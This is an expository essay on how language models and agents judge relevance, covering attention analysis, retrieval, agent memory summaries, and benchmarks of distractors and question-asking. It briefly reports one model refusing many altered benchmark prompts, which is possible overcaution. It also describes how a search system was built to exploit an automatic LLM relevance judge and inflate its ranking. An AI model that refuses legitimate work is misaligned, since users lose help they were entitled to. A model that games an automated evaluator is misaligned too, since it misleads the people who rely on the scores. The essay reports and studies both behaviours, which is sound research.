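Barbero and colleagues report that in a typical prompt to Llama 405B, a large open model, almost 80% of the attention goes to a marker that only shows where the text begins. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the attention weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the context suits the query, so the model learns to send the spare attention to a token that is always there. In a smaller model, Barbero and colleagues found a head that became active after an apostrophe and otherwise attended to the marker. The marker had the smallest value of all the tokens, so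 attending to it amounted to doing nothing.

They think this is useful because too much mixing would make the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart. After they removed the marker, the effect of changing a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", spread much further through the model.

Researchers were arguing about whether attention explains a model's output before these models existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, an older kind of model that reads words in order. One network judged a film review to be negative and gave a lot of attention to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found a very different set of attention weights, concentrated on words such as "was", that gave practically the same verdict. They also measured each word's importance directly, for example by deleting one word at a time and measuring how much the output changed.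 For film reviews, the correlation between attention and this measure was only about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each review, without showing that any trained model would produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention, the weights differed less than Jain and Wallace's alternatives had. They argued that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", because a model may have several ways to reach the same result.

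"Attention is not not Explanation" also found that the learned attention weights carried useful information. The test used a simpler network that looked at each word in isolation and had to identify diabetic patients from hospital discharge summaries. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.75 with the learned weights, 0.50 with weights from a model trained to attend differently, and 0.40 with equal weights.

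Both sides seem partly right, since attention tends to pick out useful words, but you can't tell from it how much a particular word mattered. This is probably partly because each word's vector already contains information about its neighbours by the time a network applies attention. Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed much more closely with other measures of word importance in a simpler model without this mixing. Transformers mix information between tokens at every layer, so the same caution applies to them.

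### Changing the model to see what matters

Researchers can apply something like the test of decision relevance to a model by changing something inside it and seeing whether the output changes. They may remove a component (ablation) or replace its activity with activity recorded while the model processed a different input (patching). *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, calls them the gold standard for finding which parts of a model are responsible for its behaviour.

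*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) shows how much the results of this test can differ from attention weights. The researchers trained small transformers to predict, roughly, whether equations called elliptic curves have finitely or infinitely many rational solutions. The input was a sequence of numbers. In the model they examined most closely, positions 11 and 13 received the most attention. Patching showed that position 31 had the largest effect on the answer, although it received less than 1% of the attention in the head they compared. Position 11 wasn't among the ten most influential. The attention pattern did correctly indicate that prime-numbered positions matter most.

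Patching can also reveal steps that a model never writes down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a group of features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts) for Texas. When they suppressed these features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The model was therefore using the fact that Dallas is in Texas, which the prompt didn't state.

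A related method explains why a model attends to particular parts of its input. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, asked the same model when the Second World War ended, offering 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Saying that the model answered "B" because it attended to option B explains little, since it leaves open why the model attended to that option. They found that some attention heads give high scores to a feature meaning "correct answer", which was active on 1945. When they weakened this feature on option B and added it to one of the other options, the model's answer changed.

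In that case, attention selected the correct option only because earlier layers had already worked out which one it was. Finding the relevant information can therefore require already knowing the answer, which is the same difficulty that expected utility posed for a limited agent. The model avoids this by working in stages, with each layer using what earlier layers have added to the tokens.

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Kamath and colleagues often had to intervene on many heads at once, apparently because when one head stops attending to a token, a later one may attend to it instead. Someone who removed one head at a time could therefore conclude that none of them mattered, just as either of two perfect swabs seems to add nothing once the doctor has the other. Testing every component separately also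 takes a lot of computing, and according to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), the faster approximations can be unreliable.

### When the similar passage is not the relevant one

Attention can only weigh text that is in the context. To find that text, many systems use embeddings. A program turns each passage into a single vector, placing passages with similar meanings close together, and does the same with the question. It then ranks the passages by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the question's. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

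$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

If the question's embedding were (3, 4) and a passage's were (4, 3), their cosine would be 24/25 = 0.96. A passage at (4, −3) would have a cosine of 0 with the question. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but the calculation is the same. The program needs to compute each passage's embedding only once, however many questions people later ask.

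Similarity often indicates relevance, but a passage can answer a question without resembling it. *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval* (Benescu and de Jong, 2026) gives examples from a standard collection of real web searches. When someone asked about the difference between a McDouble and a double cheeseburger, a passage beginning "One slice of cheese instead of two" had a similarity of only 0.43, even though it answers the question. For the search "lps laws definition", a passage about lipopolysaccharides, bacterial surface molecules also called LPS, scored 0.69, although the search was about laws.

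Similarity scores also don't reflect what the user is trying to decide, and the search scores each passage separately, so it can miss facts that matter only together. Suppose the man with the sore throat is allergic to penicillin and the doctor is considering clarithromycin. One page of his records lists warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and a page in a drug guide has a warning that clarithromycin can strengthen warfarin's effect. The records page doesn't mention sore throats or antibiotics, so a search for "antibiotic for sore throat" may well miss it. An agent that searches several times has a better chance, because once it has read the warning, it can search the records for warfarin. But it has to find one of the two pages before it has a reason to look for the other.

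### Asking a model what is relevant

A system can ask a language model how relevant each passage is, instead of using embeddings to measure similarity. Benescu and de Jong compared the two methods on the same web searches, using passages that people had rated from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The best language models ranked the passages about as well as the embeddings did. However, the researchers had switched off reasoning in GPT-5.1, one of the strongest models they used.

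In a second experiment, Benescu and de Jong let GPT-5.1 reason and compared its ratings with the human ones. Its average rating was 1.23, compared with 1.03 without reasoning and 0.79 for the human raters. In 94 cases, the reasoning model gave the top rating to a passage that people had rated irrelevant. Benescu and de Jong reviewed these cases and concluded that the people had been wrong in 89 of them, including the one about the slice of cheese. They argue that such datasets can't show an improvement over similarity, because the human raters also overlooked relevant passages that don't resemble the question.

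That is a fair explanation of some cases, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers judged the disagreements themselves, and they looked closely only at cases where the model's rating was much higher. Some of their verdicts are debatable. When the search was for an example of a monotonic function (one that never changes direction), they counted as relevant a passage about a share that rose "steadily and monotonically" from one election to the next, but a student looking for a formula might disagree. They also didn't test whether reasoning improves the ranking. They acknowledge that trained annotators would have to compare the two sets of ratings to determine which is better.

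Cost is another obstacle to having a language model read every passage. At reported prices, embedding a million passages of 100 tokens each costs about $15, once, while having GPT-5.1 read them all would cost at least $125 for every question. A common compromise is to select a few passages by similarity and have a language model rank them. The ranking removes similar but irrelevant passages, but it can't recover relevant ones the first step missed.

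If models become good judges of relevance, researchers could also use them instead of people to evaluate search systems. Clarke and Dietz (2024) argue against this in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They responded to a study of 75 search systems in which rankings from an automatic judge called Umbrela had a correlation of 0.89 with rankings from human judges. Some of those systems were so poor that any judge could have ranked them low. Progress in research usually depends on telling the best systems apart, and among the top 20 the correlation fell to 0.51. The two methods disagreed about which of these systems was better in 24% of pairs.

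They also showed that a system can exploit an automatic judge. They collected passages from several searches, had a language model rate them, and submitted the highest-rated ones. This entry ranked 5th when the automatic judge assessed it and 28th when people did.

The same thing could happen without any intention to cheat. Clarke and Dietz calculated what would happen if every system used Umbrela's ratings to order its own results. According to human judges, the results would generally improve. But Umbrela would then be scoring results that its own ratings had put in order. Its ratings would give twelve systems near-perfect scores above 0.95, while human ratings would put them between 0.68 and 0.72. Among the top five, the two methods would tend to rank the systems in opposite orders. People had judged only 27 of the searches, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the circularity doesn't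 depend on them.

Clarke and Dietz conclude that only human judgements can serve as the standard, because people are the ones who have to use the results. Benescu and de Jong's cheeseburger example is a problem for that view, since a person rated the answer irrelevant, but a paid rater isn't the person who wanted to know about the burgers. Both kinds of rating are proxies for whether a passage helped somebody do what they were trying to do. For the doctor's agent, one could check whether a passage led to a better prescription, which is slower but much closer to decision relevance.

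### What a long task leaves behind

An agent that works for hours accumulates far more text than its model can use at once, including search results, error messages and its own reasoning. To stay within that limit, the software may delete old search results, or the agent may save notes in a file and search them later. Often a language model summarizes the work so far, and the agent continues from the summary instead of the full history.

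The person or model writing the summary has to judge what will be relevant before knowing what will happen. Suppose the doctor's agent reads in the man's records that penicillin once gave him a rash. It concludes that his infection is probably viral, and the summary reads "sore throat, probably viral, no antibiotic, review in three days". Leaving out the rash seems reasonable at that point because it doesn't affect the plan. Three days later the man is worse and a swab is positive. The agent, working from a summary that doesn't mention the rash, suggests phenoxymethylpenicillin, which is a type of penicillin.

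A summary is an abstraction because it treats all histories that fit it as the same. This one failed when the task changed, as did the abstraction used by the delivery robot that had learned to ignore the puddle. The agent is also worse off than someone who knows they have forgotten something. Nothing in the summary indicates that there was ever an allergy, so the agent is now unaware of it and has no particular reason to check.

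The risk from these omissions accumulates even if each one is sensible. Suppose a summary drops 200 facts, each with an independent 1% chance of mattering later. The chance that at least one of them will matter is about 87%. Repeated summaries increase the risk. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a given fact, the fact has only a 59% chance of remaining after five summaries.

An agent can reverse such an error if the full history is kept in storage and something prompts the agent to look there. The summary can help by listing what it leaves out, for example by noting which file contains the full drug history. Developers can also require every summary to include certain kinds of fact, much as hospitals record allergies prominently whatever the patient has come in for. Such a rule would preserve the man's reaction to penicillin, but probably not his remark that he had eaten fish the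 night before his throat began to hurt.

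## Tests of whether language models can tell what matters

An AI agent could suggest penicillin to an allergic man even if no summary had left out his allergy. It might never ask about allergies, which is a failure to seek. It might have the allergy in its context and miss it, which is a failure to notice. Or it might report the allergy correctly when asked but still suggest penicillin, which is a failure to weigh. These are all omission errors. The agent could also make an intrusion error by giving weight to something that should not count. For example, it might recommend an antibiotic for a virus because the records mention another patient's abscess.

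These failures need different fixes. A larger context won't help an agent that doesn't ask questions, and an agent that asks better questions will still fail if it ignores the answers. Researchers can rarely tell from a wrong recommendation which failure caused it, so they have to design tests that distinguish the failures.

### Arithmetic with a sentence too many

The early tests used school arithmetic, where it is easy to be sure that a fact is irrelevant. Suppose a baker sells 30 rolls in the morning and 20 in the afternoon, and 4 of the afternoon's rolls are slightly burnt. She sells 50 rolls in total, so a model that answers 46 has wrongly subtracted the burnt ones.

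In 2023, Shi and colleagues showed that adding irrelevant sentences to math word problems could substantially reduce language models' accuracy, as *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) recounts. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a sentence that a competent solver would ignore. According to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), accuracy fell by up to 65%, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

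The result shows an intrusion error, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion. Most school problems require every number they give, so a model trained on many of them has some reason to use the 4. People also tend to assume that what they are told is relevant. Using the burnt rolls is still a mistake, but a solver could be reasoning and still make it, if it falsely assumed that every number in the question was relevant.

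Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on arithmetic problems in Bengali with added distractors. On one set of problems, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 (3B), a small model without special training in reasoning, fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. Reasoning models did much better but still lost 14 to 20 percentage points, and they wrote about five times as many tokens per problem. The most harmful distractors gave a quantity belonging to somebody else, such as the number of rolls another baker sold. Such a sentence resembles the relevant ones more closely than a remark about the weather would.

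Other researchers have made the distractors longer and harder to recognise. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) used a language model to write long documents that matched each problem's topic and style without changing the correct answer. The prompt suggested including typical pitfalls and reasoning that almost works. These documents are closer to what an agent finds when it searches the web, but they also change what the test measures. A model that follows a bad argument about the right subject has misjudged the argument, which is a different mistake from adding up numbers that have nothing to do with the question.

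### Long contexts and medical records

A model's own earlier work can also be irrelevant to the problem it is solving. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) gave models several unrelated mathematical problems to solve one after another in a single context. Open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) became less accurate on the later problems, although nothing in the earlier solutions bore on them. The paper suggests that the accumulated reasoning dilutes the model's attention. This is plausible, but the decline alone doesn't establish it, since accuracy could also fall if models wrote less about each later problem.

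The same benchmark altered the text of competition problems in 13 ways. Most of the strongest commercial models still performed well, except Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts. Open reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. The alterations disrupted the text instead of adding irrelevant facts, so these results are only indirect evidence of whether models can tell what matters.

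*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) tested how irrelevant facts affect models that read chest X-rays, a task where mistakes could harm patients. The researchers added up to five realistic reports from the patient's past, about other parts of the body or unrelated findings. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85. General-purpose open models were the most sensitive to the added reports. The paper concludes that models treat all the text they receive as equally informative, which seems too strong for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

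A small change in average accuracy can hide many changed decisions. If accuracy among 100 patients falls by two points, two correct readings may have become wrong, or ten may have become wrong while eight wrong ones became right. Because the old reports had no bearing on any of these readings, all 18 changes in the second case would be intrusion errors, including the eight that corrected a mistake. The researchers therefore also counted how often correct readings became wrong.

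It is harder in medicine than in arithmetic to be sure that a detail is irrelevant. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared how models and clinicians responded to changes in a patient's gender or in the style or format of a case description. Gender sometimes matters, for example when pregnancy rules out a drug, so the researchers had to choose gender changes that should not affect treatment. Replacing the description with a summary written by a language model changed clinicians' decisions but not the models'. The clinicians may have been right to decide differently, because a summary can leave out or play down clinical details, so this result does not establish that they made an intrusion error.

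Most medical tests of language models require little sorting of relevant from irrelevant information. *Beyond MedQA* (2025), a survey of research on clinical decisions, reports that most of this work still uses tidy cases with multiple-choice answers. Real records contain many redundant laboratory results, which are hard to invent convincingly. Doctors also have to ask for information that is not yet in the records, and a test that supplies every necessary fact can't show whether a model would ask for it.

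### Which cards the models opened

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, let models choose some of the information they read. In one scenario, 600 people face a disease. A safe programme saves 200 of them for certain, while a risky one has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. Another version describes the same safe programme as certain death for 400 people. People tend to prefer the safe option when they read about lives saved and to gamble when they read about deaths.

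All six models did the same. Across four such scenarios, they chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points more often when the wording described gains. If the two versions mean the same thing, this is an intrusion error. Arguably they differ, because "200 people are saved" doesn't quite say that the other 400 die. But that argument is weaker for the scenarios about money, equipment and forests, where the models also responded to the wording.

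The models could then open up to two, three or four of seven information cards, which had names such as "Cost", "Timing" and "Worst case". With two cards, the effect of the wording was smaller in every model. It fell clearly below ten points in only 2 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit, and in GPT-4o-mini it was larger with four cards than with none. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, which could push a model towards the safe option under either wording. Under the gain wording, the models already chose that option nearly every time, so the cards could reduce the effect without helping the models to ignore the wording.

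When it could open only two cards, GPT-4.1 opened "Reliability" in 92% of runs and "Worst case" in 89%, and almost never opened "Cost", "Timing" or "Side effects". In the disease scenario, the worst-case card only restated what the description already implied, while the timing card added that the risky programme would take about two weeks to have an effect. GPT-4.1 therefore mostly chose cards with information it could already have worked out.

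That was not necessarily a poor choice. The models had to choose their cards before reading any of them, and a card called "Worst case" might well have contained something new and decisive. Because neither programme was plainly better, the experiment can show what the models looked for but not whether they looked for the right things.

The researchers also gave the original scenarios to 198 students, who opened cards one at a time and could stop whenever they liked. They reported how many cards the students opened but not which ones. Students opened all four permitted cards in 54% of the gain-worded decisions and 34% of the loss-worded ones. The loss-worded scenarios always came last, so tiredness may explain the difference. When students opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 19 percentage points more often in the gain-worded scenarios than in the loss-worded ones. There was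 no clear difference when they opened more cards, but this doesn't show that reading more reduced the effect of the wording, because the students chose how much to read and each topic appeared in only one wording.

All six models answered without reasoning first. Chandramouli and Gernand cite another 2026 study, by Ge and colleagues, which found that this kind of wording had little effect on reasoning models.

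### Facts that a solver can price

To judge whether an agent asks good questions, researchers need to know which answers matter. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) calculate this with optimisation software. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses, and they describe it as ongoing work. The agent receives a short request and records that are incomplete or out of date. An operator knows the missing facts, for example that one driver has to be back by 10:00 today. The agent can question the operator and use a solver before it submits a plan.

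A plan's loss is 1 if it is unworkable. Otherwise the loss is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the agent already knows a set *S* of the hidden facts, and let θ<sub>S</sub> be the planning problem as it stands given those facts. If ℓ(*x*; θ) is the loss of plan *x* in problem θ, the worth of a further fact *h* is

$$\Delta_h(S)=\min_x\max\{\ell(x;\theta_S),\ \ell(x;\theta_{S\cup\{h\}})\}$$

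For each plan, the solver calculates the loss if the fact holds and the loss if it doesn't, and takes the larger of the two. It then picks the plan whose larger loss is smallest. That loss, called minimax regret, is the most the agent could lose under the safest plan because it doesn't know the fact.

Suppose a van can take a 100-kilometre route over a bridge or a 120-kilometre route around the river. If the bridge is open, the longer route has a loss of 0.2. If it is closed, the bridge route is unworkable and has a loss of 1, while the longer route is the best available. The longer route is therefore the safest choice. It loses at most 0.2, so knowing whether the bridge is closed is worth 0.2.

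Unlike the value of information, regret doesn't use probabilities. The fact is worth 0.2 whether the bridge closes every week or once a century. An agent that put the chance of closure at 1% would drive over the bridge without asking, with an expected loss of only 0.01. Regret suits a benchmark because nobody has to decide how likely each hidden fact was, but it can give a high value to a question that a sensible agent would skip.

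One task is to plan the shortest set of door-to-door rides for two vehicles. The table gives the value of each of three hidden facts, first to an agent that knows only the records and then to one that knows all the other hidden facts.

| Hidden fact | Worth given only the records | Worth given all the other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, not 11:40 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| No ride may last longer than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
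| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |

Knowing the ride limit alone has no value because a best plan based on the records already keeps every ride under 25 minutes. Once the other facts have changed the plan, the shortest routes would keep somebody in a vehicle for more than 25 minutes, so the limit matters. An agent that considered each fact separately would dismiss the limit, just as someone betting on whether two coins match would wrongly ignore both coins if they considered each one separately. The return time of vehicle 1, by contrast, matters a great deal at first but very little once the agent knows everything else.

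Tang and colleagues call the return time of vehicle 2 a twin. It has the same form as the fact about vehicle 1 and sounds just as important, but it doesn't affect which plan is best. An agent that asks about everything will learn both facts, while one that works out which facts could change its plan should learn more of the relevant ones.

Another task, blending ingredients to make candy, shows why a fact can cost money without being relevant to the plan. With all the correct prices, the best possible profit is $2,800. If the price of glucose syrup had stayed as the records have it, the profit would have been $3,250. But the same blend is best at either price, so to an agent that knows the other facts, the syrup price is worth nothing. The lower profit is unavoidable. The price of maltose does change the best blend, and knowing it is worth 0.093. (The syrup price could still matter to someone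 deciding whether to make candy at all.)

### Plans that fail for want of a question

Tang and colleagues tested four models and scored the first plan each submitted, before any feedback.

| Model | Questions per task | Infeasible first plans | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
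| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the models received every hidden fact at the start, only 5–28% of their first plans were infeasible, so most of the infeasible plans came from missing facts. The three models that asked questions regularly learned relevant facts only slightly more often than they learned twins, and this difference disappeared on a group of 17 larger tasks. On those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions but learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

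The comparison with twins is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it appears. Learning that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 changes nothing, but before asking, the agent couldn't rule out an earlier time that would have disrupted its plan. Asking about a patient's fever can be worthwhile for the same reason, even if the answer turns out not to matter. For most facts, the benchmark considers only the recorded value and the true one, although some tasks also include other plausible values. A good agent might therefore ask about some twins. The infeasible plans are harder to excuse, because the agents knew that the first plan would count, and on average they stopped asking well before the limit of 15 messages from the operator.

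The operator answers only questions about a specific object, such as "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?", and reveals nothing when asked "Are there any other constraints?" Without this rule, an agent could obtain every fact with one general question, and the test would not measure its judgement. But a real dispatcher might answer the general question, so agents might fail less often in an ordinary office. The rule also penalizes agents for overlooking a possible constraint, since an agent has to think of a limit on ride times before it can ask about one.

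How people respond to a wrong plan also affects the results. The researchers recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people played the operator. In 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, people rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. An ordinary simulated operator withheld the fact in 7% of such replies. The main test used a simulated operator adjusted to behave more like the people, which withheld the fact in 48%.

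An agent can often improve a rejected plan even if it sought information poorly. GLM-5.3 Flash asked for almost no information, yet two chances to revise reduced its average loss from 0.98 to 0.62. Looking only at final plans would therefore miss much of the failure to seek information.

These figures are provisional. Each model attempted each task once per condition, with a single random seed, and three of the four models are the cheaper "Flash" versions. GPT-6.1 Sol's 95% intervals for relevant facts (42–63%) and twins (30–53%) overlap considerably, so the size of its preference is uncertain.

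Agents may also fail to seek information because they don't question their assumptions. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, changed simulated environments so that actions no longer had their usual effects. In one, every command to a robot arm moved it to a point slightly away from the target. Using an existing planning method that revises failed plans, Gemini Flash 2.0 succeeded in 98–100% of normal trials but only 2–6% of the altered ones. When prompted to test its understanding before planning, the model succeeded in 80% of the altered trials.

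The same prompt raised GPT-4o's success with the arm to only 22%, and it didn't improve on the existing method for stacking several piles of blocks when an unknown block might be in storage. Both models are now old. The result with the arm shows that a model could make a useful check it had not been making, but the researchers had already suggested in the prompt that something might be wrong.

### Noticing that a cost is missing

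To detect that something is wrong with a problem, a model may need to identify which facts the decision requires. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested this with simple choices between acting and not acting. As with the doctor's threshold for treating, the losses from the two possible mistakes determine how high the probability must be before a model should act. In one case, a university decides whether to offer a student extra support. The loss is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to help a student who then drops out, so the university should offer support if the chance of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or about 9.1%.

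The researchers built 200 cases from 20 public datasets, in areas such as medicine, finance and education. They first asked six small open models for a probability based only on the evidence. In a new conversation, they gave the models the same evidence and the costs, and asked for a probability and an action. They varied the costs and described them in eight ways, for example as insurance or as a bet.

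When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, between a quarter and half of their actions contradicted the probability they had just stated. A model might put a student's risk of dropping out at 30% and still withhold support, which is a failure to weigh. The stated probabilities also moved by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would explain. This is an intrusion error, because the harm of missing a dropout is not evidence about whether this student will drop out.

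Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on examples that paired each model's original probability with the action that probability implied. Training on short answers reduced the unwanted movement in probabilities to between 0.02 and 0.12 and made the actions more consistent. The improvement in actions carried over well to new subjects, but less well to new descriptions of the costs. When training excluded a whole family of descriptions, 16–43% of actions still contradicted the model's stated probability.

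To test whether models notice missing information, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In the university case, a remark that the intervention takes about 45 minutes replaced the cost of unnecessary support. The model had to report which cost was missing, if any, and choose an action only if it had both. Without training or written reasoning, the models identified the situation correctly in 11–43% of cases. After training, the smallest Gemma model did so in 85% of cases and the others in at least 93%.

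Learning to notice missing costs made the models worse at choosing an action. When one model did both in the same short answer, its action contradicted its stated probability in 12–27% of the cases with no missing costs. Results improved when one trained model checked for missing costs and passed complete cases to another that specialised in the decision. Five of the six pairs gave the right response in 88–99% of cases.

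This is good evidence that small models can learn both to notice missing facts and to weigh the facts they have, at least when they know what kind of fact might be missing. The answer format listed the possibilities, so the models didn't have to work out that costs were worth checking. They also didn't have to look for the missing cost once they noticed it was absent. The scores measure whether a model acts consistently with its own probability estimate, not whether the estimate is accurate, so a model that gave the student a wildly wrong probability could still get full marks for acting on it.

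### Reading the facts and acting wrongly

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested whether models notice the relevant facts separately from whether they give those facts due weight when choosing. In 19,663 situations from simulated homes, customer service, web browsing and other settings, they asked each model what to do next. In separate questions about the same situations, they asked about the facts, such as what the agent was carrying or whether its last action had worked. They mostly studied fast models that choose an action from a list without writing out any reasoning.

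For the six most accurate systems, 73–85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. Some of these errors may not be failures to weigh the facts, because the questions may have left out a fact that the decision required. Some actions marked wrong were also as good as the official answer. In a text-based cooking game, this was true of 96% of the mistakes that GPT-6.1 Sol, a reasoning model included for comparison, made after getting the facts right.

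The researchers created 1,200 situations in which four facts determined the correct action. The model had to apply the first of four rules whose condition held, or a default action if none did. Each situation had a history that established these four facts and four others that no rule mentioned. JEV, a commercial model, read the relevant facts almost perfectly, and it always chose correctly when it received a plain list of the facts instead of the history. Given only the history, it chose correctly 79% of the time. Adding a list of the relevant facts to the history raised this to 97%, and adding a list of the irrelevant ones lowered it to 75%.

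Working from the history alone, JEV made 251 mistakes. In 125 it skipped the correct rule and applied a later one whose condition also held. In 103 it acted on a true fact that no rule mentioned. Another model, Clef, mostly made this second kind of mistake, and removing the irrelevant facts from the history raised its accuracy by 33 points to 92%. GPT-6.1 Sol was right 93% of the time and misread at least one relevant fact in most of its 86 errors. A model's score can therefore fall because it skips the correct rule, uses an irrelevant fact or misreads a relevant one.

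Giving JEV its own factual answers along with the history raised its accuracy from 79% to 97%. Factual answers helped much less in the original situations, where even correct ones added no more than about 7 points for all but two systems. In a sample from the simulated home, telling JEV the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or cleaning it, added 16 points, while facts about the situation added only about 5. An agent that doesn't know its next goal has little basis for deciding which facts matter, even if it reads them well.

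### A value that the model does not use

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked inside the model for failures to weigh information. They studied three open models on two tasks. In one, an agent crosses a five-by-five grid while seeing only the cells next to it. In the other, it shops on a simulated website. The agents often went back and forth between the same two positions or pages, even after they had seen enough to choose better.

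The researchers trained a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate how good each available action was. In the grid, a move was good if it left a short path to the goal, given the obstacles seen so far. On the website, they estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue 40 times from that click and averaging the results.

In 34–58% of the grid situations, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%. On the website, these figures were 40–44% and 8–13%. The probe also did well in the grid when an obstacle required a detour, so it wasn't just detecting which cell was closest to the goal.

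A probe can read a value from a model's activity even if the model hasn't calculated that value for its own use. The researchers trained the probe on correct answers, so it may have worked out the value from other information in the activity, such as the positions of obstacles. When they pushed the activity in the direction the probe used to read value, the model's choices changed little. They had more success by first learning how the activity normally changes when one action is better than another, then imposing that change.

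With this method, Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal on 30% of 100 test maps, up from 14%. Qwen2.5-32B's average score on the shopping tasks rose from 0.36 to 0.45. But the probe determined which action to favour, so some of the improvement may have come from the probe's training. In the grid, the researchers also replaced impossible moves with the valid move that the probe rated highest. The experiment shows that they could use information in the models' activity to improve the models' choices, but not that the models had evaluated the actions correctly and then failed to use the result.

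## Whether relevance can be computed at all

Better training may reduce the errors language models make about relevance. But some philosophers, biologists and cognitive scientists go further than Fodor and argue that no computer program could ever do everything a living thing does when it finds what is relevant. Their argument concerns relevance realization, the continuing process by which an organism comes to treat some things as mattering.

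### A theory of the process

The term "relevance realization" comes from the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and his colleagues. In *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012) argue that the need to explain this process arises throughout cognitive science. To solve a problem or follow a conversation, a person must already be picking out the right features.

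In the recorded lecture *Ep. 31 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, Vervaeke argues that there can be a scientific theory of relevance realization but not of relevance. Scientists can study gold because pieces of gold have a lot in common, so what they learn from one piece holds for the next. The facts that could matter to the doctor with the sore-throat patient include a fish supper, a prescription for warfarin and a buttoned collar. These have nothing in common except that each might bear on her choice, so studying one would teach her nothing about the others.

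Vervaeke compares relevance to biological fitness. No trait makes an animal fit everywhere. White fur, for example, hides a hare in snow but exposes it on bare ground. A list of fit traits therefore couldn't explain fitness. Darwin explained the process that produces fitness, in which the individuals that suit their surroundings leave more offspring. Vervaeke wants a similar explanation of how an organism keeps adjusting what it senses and does to suit a changing situation.

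*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024), which Vervaeke co-wrote, adds that relevance depends on the organism as well as its surroundings. The viscosity of water matters to a paramecium, a single-celled organism so small that it has to drill through water as if through syrup. It hardly matters to a porpoise, which instead needs a body shape that lets water flow past easily.

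Vervaeke and his colleagues describe what they call opponent processing, in which an organism keeps adjusting the balance between competing strategies, such as exploiting the food it has found and exploring for something better.

A swimming bacterium is a simple case. The cell swims forward, tumbles, and sets off in a new direction. It tumbles less often when the sugar around it is getting stronger, which carries it towards food, and more often when a toxin is getting stronger. If sugar and a toxin come from the same direction, the two responses oppose each other. The cell may keep going while the toxin is weak and turn away as it gets stronger. Its behaviour depends on the balance between the two chemicals, so it doesn't first have to classify either as "the relevant one".

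This doesn't yet explain why the balance is usually a good one. For the bacterium, the explanation is natural selection, since cells that swam into poison left few descendants. A computer could also do what the bacterium does, because a few lines of code could make a simulated cell tumble more or less often. Jaeger and colleagues accept that the 2012 account still treats relevance as something an algorithm could work out. They think this is because the account takes the organism's goals for granted.

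### The argument against algorithms

Their own argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Organisms live in a large world, where nobody can list in advance everything that might turn out to be relevant.
2. An algorithm works within a predefined formal ontology, a fixed set of symbols and rules that determines what it can represent. Someone outside the program has to supply this.
3. Things are relevant to an agent only in relation to goals of its own. If nothing is good or bad for you, nothing is relevant to you.
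4. Such goals come from a living system's self-maintenance. A cell constantly rebuilds itself and dies if it stops, so it has a stake in what happens.
5. No algorithm can therefore fully capture relevance realization, although it can imitate parts of it.

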